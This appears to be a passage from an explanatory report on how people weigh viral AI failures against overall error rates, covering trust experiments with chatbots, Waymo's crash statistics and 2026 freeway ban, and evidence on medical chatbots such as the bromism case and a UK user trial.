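The score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and *α* is the weight on the wrong ones. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). People judged GPT-4 the best of the eight models when the weights were equal (a threshold of 50%) and the worst when *α* was 99 (a threshold of 99%).

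That reversal has attracted attention because it suggests that stronger models are more dangerous where errors have serious consequences, but it is very small. With errors weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average probability of failure that people assigned to the questions a model got wrong. It was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model, so on the questions each model failed, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. Each score came from 500 pairs of questions, and a gap of that size could be chance. A better-supported conclusion is that people were overconfident in every model, including the best, on the questions it got wrong. These models are now old, and newer ones fail on different questions.

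### Absurd mistakes and impressive successes

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) proposed that people make such errors because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for AI, which they call *human projection*. A person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, and one who solves a hard problem is probably good at it. Neither inference worked for ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem.

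In one experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on these problems, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups expected fewer right answers on harder problems, but difficulty had only half as much effect on predictions about ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem and gained more after a success on a hard one. Raux says in MIT IDE's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes."

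People who take a showcase discovery as proof of general reliability are overreacting to a hard success. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either AI or a person, and see each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The black-box presentation also raised the share who found the best policy from 55% to 73%.

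Dreyfuss and Raux tested reactions to absurd mistakes with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood someone else's question. Half saw misunderstandings that a person might plausibly have made, and half saw stranger ones, although other parents had rated the two sets of answers equally useless. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical parent who asks which car seat to buy. Explaining where in the car to install one would be a plausible misunderstanding, and recommending a baby food would be a stranger one.

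Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. Of the parents who saw them, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, Dewey, instead of to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. About six parents who saw the strange mistakes (1.3%) went on to use Dewey, compared with about fifteen of the others (3.3%). These numbers are small, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so many of the parents who turned it down were probably wrong to do so. Strange mistakes may even be safer, because parents wouldn't choose a car seat based on advice about baby food.

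*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar projection when people predict an AI's choices. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average prediction was closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) did not confirm that mistakes on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right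 diagram.

The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are also consistent with a true difference of about three cents, which is as much as two extra failures lowered the bid. On one secondary measure, a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, failures on easy diagrams did lower expectations more than failures on hard ones. The study is therefore evidence against a large effect in this setting but doesn't rule out a modest one.

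The researchers suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if they can see the pattern in them, as they do with a calculator that can't hold a conversation. Their participants could see that the failures were all at one end of the scale, and they got a summary of the results. A parent who saw Dewey answer the wrong question saw no such pattern. Failing to draw a simple diagram is also less absurd than recommending baby food to someone who wants a car seat.

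*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that people rate an AI lower when its error is absurd, but that most of the drop comes from the error itself. In three experiments, participants rated an AI that had to spot people near a railway line. A miss lowered its rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would easily have seen them.

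People also generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, using real news articles in some of the studies. People who learned of a failure by a government algorithm expected more failures from a different algorithm. They generalised less from one official's failure to another official. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much the same. That assumption is poor for government systems, which various contractors and agencies build separately, but better for chatbots, since many products run on the same few companies' models.

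### Advisers that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) reported four preregistered experiments in which many people did not abandon a chatbot that kept making mistakes, although the earlier results might suggest they would.

Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, some advisers were always right and others always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. The researchers told some participants, but not others, the correct answer after each conversation.

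| Participants in the fifth conversation | Switched, after four right answers from the adviser | Switched, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, had learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, had not learned them | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of their answer and correct, had learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of their answer and correct, had not learned them | 38% | 48% |

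The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from one experiment with 420 students. About half of them talked to the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The final advice in that experiment was always wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so an adviser's record had no detectable effect on people who never learned the right answers.

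Even participants who did learn them followed a consistently wrong adviser 61% of the time when they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance, which makes this less foolish than it sounds. But people who had seen the adviser fail four times out of four had good reason to do the opposite of what it said. They also knew it was unreliable, rating it 2.5 out of 7.

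Participants could sometimes tell when an argument was false. In the third experiment, some participants never learned the correct answers. When an adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it won them over 81% of the time if its claim was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But resisting a false argument did not make them trust the adviser less later. Parents reacted in the opposite way to Dewey's strange mistakes, and the results probably differ because nobody confirmed to these participants that the adviser had been wrong.

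The experiments exaggerate some of the danger. The advisers were trying to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. The models were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both now outdated. An assistant that is always wrong is also unrealistic, but one that had been right half the time was just as persuasive with unsure participants who never learned the answers. It persuaded 88% of them.

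### How people can overreact and underreact

The fourth experiment helps reconcile these results with algorithm aversion. It compared AI advisers with human ones, and all participants learned the correct answers. AI advisers persuaded 90% of participants in the final conversation after four right answers, and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. Mistakes therefore reduced trust in the AI far more than trust in humans, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted, but an AI with a mixed record was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right. This may be partly because the human advisers often knew little about the question and explained even correct answers badly.

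Trust in AI started high, so it could drop further. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found similarly high expectations of AI among 203 people who answered sets of 12 trivia questions. Those who received no scores guessed that an AI had got 3.0 more questions right per set than they had, and that another person had got 0.8 more.

People also can't react to an error they don't know about. A viral screenshot comes with the error identified, usually by a caption. Most wrong answers in everyday use look like right ones, and the user may never find out. Someone could therefore refuse to use AI search because of the pizza glue answer and still believe a wrong date for the opening of Bob Marley's museum.

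Users' accounts are consistent with this mixture. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 187 of whom used language models. About half said invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. This was a survey, not an experiment, and people may misjudge their own reactions. Some apparently lost trust because of an example in the questionnaire. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and was considering giving up ChatGPT.

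Even people who know exactly how many errors a system has made may underreact to the number. In the diagram study, the best bid was 50 cents times the chance of success. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, they would have bid the amounts in the last column.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
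| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Four extra failures should have lowered the bids by 20 cents but lowered them by only six. Ten attempts are a small sample, so participants were right not to rely entirely on the observed rate. They also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do it. But if such doubts explain why the first group bid 27 cents instead of 45, the last group should have bid 15 cents.

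### Ways of presenting failures and scores

These experiments give some guidance on how to present evidence about AI to the public. People take denominators into account, since ratings in the train study depended on both how many mistakes the AI made and how many opportunities it had to make them. Repeated scores seem to work better than a single summary. When Kelly and colleagues told participants after each set of 12 questions how many the AI had got right, participants adjusted their estimates within four to six sets, but at the end they still rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

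In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, seeing an algorithm outperform a person did not eliminate participants' aversion to it. Replying to a screenshot of an AI's mistake with "people make mistakes too" may therefore not restore much confidence, even where the AI is better. In the first study, though, participants saw the comparison one student at a time, and a table of total errors on each side might restore more.

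General warnings seem to have little effect. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but most of those who were unsure followed its advice anyway. Because everyone got the warning, the experiments can't show whether the warning helped a little.

Changing how people think of AI has worked better. The "black box" description reduced excessive reliance, and Longoni and colleagues found evidence that people generalise less from one AI's failure when they know how much AI systems differ. Journalists can apply the second result by naming the product and version that failed instead of writing that "AI" failed.

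*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other ways researchers have developed to reduce algorithm aversion, such as letting users choose how to train the algorithm or explaining that it considers individual characteristics. Reducing aversion helps when the algorithm is better than the alternative, but a vendor could use the same techniques to win trust for a bad algorithm.

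None of these experiments tested whether it helps to label an example as typical or extreme, which would be the easiest change for a newspaper to make. Researchers could show everyone the same screenshot of an AI assistant's booking for 31 April. One group would see only the screenshot, a second would also learn that it was the worst of 40,000 bookings, and a third would see it next to an ordinary mistake, such as a booking for the wrong Tuesday. Everyone would estimate the assistant's error rate, and the best presentation would bring those estimates closest to the true figure.

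## Crash records and single incidents of driverless cars

People can compare viral failures of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, with a known failure rate. American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

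The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, did its own study of about 50 million of those miles, driven from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, a rate 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

### How to build a crash rate

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed cars per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed car for every 100 miles. Waymo's figures count Waymo cars in crashes, so the human figures have to count cars too. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

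The choice of which crashes to count matters even more. Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any contact. Human drivers report far less, and about a third of their crashes with injuries never reach the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and raises its estimate of the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes.

Teoh and colleagues screened the robotaxi crashes rather than adjusting the human figures. They began with 1,692 federal records from several companies, which covered 977 separate incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe"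 for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

That judgment has an enormous effect on the result, as the study's own counts for driverless Waymo cars show.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

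Using the top row would compare every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police. The researchers chose the middle row, which is less favourable to Waymo than the bottom one. Their judgments are also consistent with the limited information in the records on police involvement, which was 16% in the "no" cases, 42% in the "maybe" cases and 68% in the "yes" cases.

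Finally, the human crash rate has to come from similar driving. Both analyses use local crash records and leave out freeways. The institute compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It does this because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

### Why the two figures differ

The institute's 68% covers every crash worth reporting to the police, while Waymo's 82% covers only crashes with injuries. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figure is 81%.

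This agreement is partly luck, because the rates behind the two percentages are very different. Waymo's analysis has about two and a half times as many injury crashes per million miles as the institute's, both for Waymo's cars (0.67 against 0.28) and for human drivers (3.77 against 1.51). Waymo counts any alleged injury to anyone, whereas the institute screened out many minor complaints. For human drivers, Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. The table shows the result without that correction.

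| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figure | Without the correction | Institute's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two sources then nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is still more than three times the institute's. Much of the gap is probably due to geography, since the institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself. The institute also warns that its mileage figures for the area changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

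Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco, and that figure deserves the least trust. But even the institute's uncorrected rate for human drivers is nearly twice Waymo's rate there, so the choice of comparison changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't remove it.

In Austin, the institute found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than the human rate. Waymo had just begun operating there and had two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. Neither crash counted as an injury crash, but that is equally weak evidence. By the rule of three, having no injury crashes in 555,000 miles is consistent with a rate of up to 5.4 per million miles, nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million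 miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, about 11 instead of 68.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's 50 million miles are enough for a useful comparison with 222 billion human miles, although Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* repeats the common objection that they are too few. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group and depends on its number of crashes. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's distance, and Waymo had 64. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 75%, and another trillion human miles would hardly narrow that range.

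*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects better objections from engineers and safety researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan says Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the comparison answers only part of this objection. In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so the size of the effect is unknown. Slow streets make crashes less severe, which probably makes Waymo's figure for serious injuries look better, but busy city streets also have more crashes per mile.

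Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that Waymo's cars drive around half their California miles without a passenger, so there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, and that those crashes were less likely to injure anybody. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside. The airbag figure is the best answer to the critics because it also doesn't depend on the correction for unreported human crashes.

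Empty miles still matter to someone deciding between a robotaxi and their own car. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its cars would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate instead of 82%. The gap would be wider in a comparison with human taxi drivers, who also drive some of their miles without passengers.

Other critics question how much of the record reflects the cars' own driving. Remote staff help the cars in confusing situations, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of that help. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with the industry's best practices. The record is fair evidence about the whole service, including its staff, but the results may not hold if the company adds cars faster than staff. Koopman would also restart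 the count of miles after every major software update, since the new version might be worse. Waymo says it tests each version thoroughly and that dividing up the miles would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Both concerns are valid, so publishing results for each year would be a sensible compromise.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but beating it doesn't show that robotaxis drive as well as a careful, sober person. Waymo says it can't use crash records to compare its cars with careful, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles those people drive.

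The data on deaths are too sparse to show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles the cars had driven by the two fatal crashes they had been in, neither of which they directly caused. The result is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. But at that average rate, 1.6 deaths would be expected over 127 million miles, and two or more would happen by chance nearly half the time. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, as the RAND calculation would suggest.

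Both analyses also rely on Waymo for the crash reports and the mileage, so the institute's study counts the crashes independently but uses the company's data. Two of the study's three researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its classifications. Because two quite different methods agree, a large counting error is unlikely. Neither method would reveal crashes that Waymo had failed to report, though hiding a crash with injuries would be risky for a company that regulators watch closely.

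### The freeway incidents of 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. A video of the second incident spread widely.

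On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, where California has no authority, but continued to operate normally on city streets. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

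Two recalls followed on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each apparently covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has no final fix for this fault and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

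### Did the regulator overreact?

Critics of the freeway ban can point to eleven incidents in six weeks that hurt nobody, one famous video, and a company whose cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. When the institute's study came out in July, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association warned against overreacting to "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and the DMV's public statements didn't include the rate at which either they or robotaxis do so. Riders who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may go with a human driver instead, and if robotaxis are safer, some of those riders will be hurt in crashes that nobody will trace to the ban.

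In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) argues that people compare driverless cars with an idealised version of themselves, and that people die because of the resulting delays.

The low injury rates exclude freeways, which leaves a serious gap in the argument in this case. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its published record doesn't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

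The regulator's defenders can also point out that similar incidents had happened before. Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones on 18 May, and Waymo then paused freeway trips. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing ramp-closure signs. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the June recall notice listed more than a dozen such cases, and that freeway trips resumed later in the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Another series of incursions after the repair is strong evidence that the repair did not work, however many miles the cars had driven in between.

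The cars also share their software. Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same place, whereas after one person misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly. None of the eleven incidents caused injuries, but even if they were independent, that record would be consistent with harm in up to 24% of such incidents. Cars that enter the same closure are not independent, so the true limit is higher. The people at risk are construction workers on foot, who never agreed to take part in a test. A commenter quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* makes the related point that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death by saying that people die of cancer anyway.

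The regulator has the better case. It acted on a repeated, specific failure that the crash rates could not have revealed, and it restricted only the roads where the failure happened. Taking the cars off city streets would have been an overreaction, because there is good evidence that they are safer there than the average driver. The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are dangerous overall, and the video alone would have been a poor reason for a ban.

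Better data could still change this assessment. The most useful denominator would be the number of freeway closures the cars encountered rather than miles driven. Waymo could probably work this out, since its cars record where they go. A comparable figure for human drivers would be harder to get.

### Harms outside the crash count

Crash rates leave out some of the worst things a robotaxi can do. The Verge reported that in March 2026 a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A death caused by such a delay would not be counted in the crash rate.

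Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025 (Northeastern Global News, *How safe are self-driving cars really?*, 2025). Zipper explains that the cars had been driving past stopped school buses. *Driverless cars can be unnerving, but what does Waymo's safety research say?* (Turnbull, 2026) describes reports from Atlanta of cars entering active crime scenes and of passengers stranded in floodwater. A passenger may also be trapped if someone threatening stands in front of the car, since it will not drive at a person.

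The company sometimes answers complaints about such harms by citing its injury rate. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after a Waymo car hit a dog and a passenger's post about it spread, Waymo said its cars had far fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers. That may be true, but the rate counts injuries to people and doesn't measure how often the cars hit animals.

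Critics can make the opposite mistake and assume that robotaxis block ambulances and pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Human drivers do both, and no national database counts either kind of incident. A fair comparison would need counts of how often each group encountered an ambulance or a stopped school bus and how often it responded wrongly.

How well Waymo's cars handled a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 depends on what people count. Traffic lights failed across a third of the city. The cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Videos showed stalled robotaxis clustered at junctions with their hazard lights on. Slotkin replies that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury, while about 115 Americans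 die in human-driven crashes on an average day.

The 7,000 junctions are a useful denominator that the videos lacked. The 115 deaths are much less useful because they come from the driving of a whole country. At the average American death rate, a fleet of Waymo's size would usually go weeks or months without a death, so a day without one is no sign of better driving. The absence of crashes also does not settle whether the fleet was ready for an emergency, since stalled cars can hold up fire engines. A single cause stopped many of the cars at once, whereas human drivers rarely all fail at the same time.

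### New settings and other companies' cars

Waymo's average is good evidence about similar driving. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and is 87% in Atlanta, the newest of the five areas. It is reasonable to expect a large reduction in a similar city with similar weather too. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so their records are almost no guide to a winter in Minneapolis. Similarly, reweighting results from city streets can't show how a car behaves in a freeway work zone, because the sample doesn't include any.

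Waymo's record is even weaker evidence about other companies, whose cars have different sensors, software and remote staff. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The institute judged that 41 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, were or might have been worth reporting to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, but without Cruise's mileage, the two counts can't show which company's cars crashed more often.

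In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise car. The car then drove about 20 feet to the kerb with the person pinned underneath. Regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. The crash was strong evidence of a dangerous flaw in how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision. The company's conduct was a good reason to distrust its other safety claims, but neither the crash nor the conduct is evidence that Waymo's cars have the same flaw.

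Waymo's good record doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis are safe either. By late July 2026, according to Electrek, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision. Over that distance, human drivers in the institute's study would have had one or two police-reported crashes on average, and about a one-in-five chance of having none. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the institute wants federal regulators to make every company disclose its mileage, and that Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

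## Exam scores, case reports and user trials in medicine

Nobody routinely tracks what happens to people who follow medical chatbots' advice, so these chatbots have no equivalent of Waymo's crash rate. Public arguments about medical AI have therefore relied mostly on exam marks and individual cases. But researchers have now also run large trials with members of the public and in working clinics, so it is possible to check how well exam marks and individual cases predicted the results.

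### High marks on licensing questions

MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which people need a score of about 60% to pass. ChatGPT could pass such exams soon after its launch in 2022, and GPT-4 later outscored medical students and surgery residents on some written tests. *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* cites such results as a reason for the considerable interest in using ChatGPT in health care.

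Medical exam scores are now too high to separate the leading models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three 2025 models on MedQA questions and reports scores of 92% for GPT-5, 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for Claude Opus 4.1. The margins of error are about six points either way, so the order could be due to chance. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) calls licensing exam scores near-perfect, but argues that they show only that a model can recall information on structured questions, not that it can reason safely with a patient who leaves things out.

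That is a good complaint about construct validity, because whoever wrote the exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by taking the history, ordering the tests and making sure that one of the options is right. A high mark still shows that a chatbot knows some medicine.

An exam format can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one under 16 different conditions. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing somebody within 24 to 48 hours.

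Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test had made ChatGPT Health choose among four letters and had not let it ask questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five general-purpose models, both in that format and as patient-style messages, and blamed the format for the failures. Their objection is fair, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is safe. Neither study involved real patients.

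### The man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He improved over a three-week stay and could then explain what he had been eating.

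He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide was once a common ingredient in medicines for insomnia and anxiety, and too much of it causes psychosis.

The report makes two causal claims, and the evidence is much stronger for one of them, that bromide made the man ill. This is close to certain. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range, and his symptoms faded as the hospital flushed it out. The evidence closely resembles the kind that Aronson and Hauben compare to catching a suspect red-handed.

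The claim that ChatGPT led the patient to bromide depends on his own account, which he gave while recovering from psychosis. His doctors never saw the conversation. They think from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they write that they will never know for certain what it told him. The case report says he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whether ChatGPT mentioned those purposes or the doctors inferred them. If ChatGPT mentioned them, he ignored a fairly strong hint that the substitution was not meant for his diet.

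The doctors asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This shows that a chatbot could give such an answer. But bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, and nobody knows whether the man mentioned food. The doctors also think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide. They are surely right, but without a chatbot the man might have searched the web instead of asking an expert.

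The case gives doctors a good reason to ask patients with unexplained symptoms where they get their health advice, as the report recommends. It also gives developers a question to test, in many wordings, on current models. It can't show how often chatbot advice leads to poisoning. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to terms of use that tell people not to treat ChatGPT as their only source. Those terms may matter in court, but they don't show how people use the product or how often its advice leads to poisoning.

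### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

Success stories about medical chatbots have the same weakness. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT found the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed. They also cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month, which would be more than 40 million people. With that many users, at least one poisoning and one brilliant diagnosis are likely whether chatbots do more harm or more good overall.

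Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors independently listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

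The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

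| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

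The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups were about equally bad at choosing what to do. Only 43% of all answers were right, and when participants were wrong, they mostly underestimated how urgent the problem was.

The first three rows of the table show where information was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario and 69% of the time in conversation. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words,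 and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

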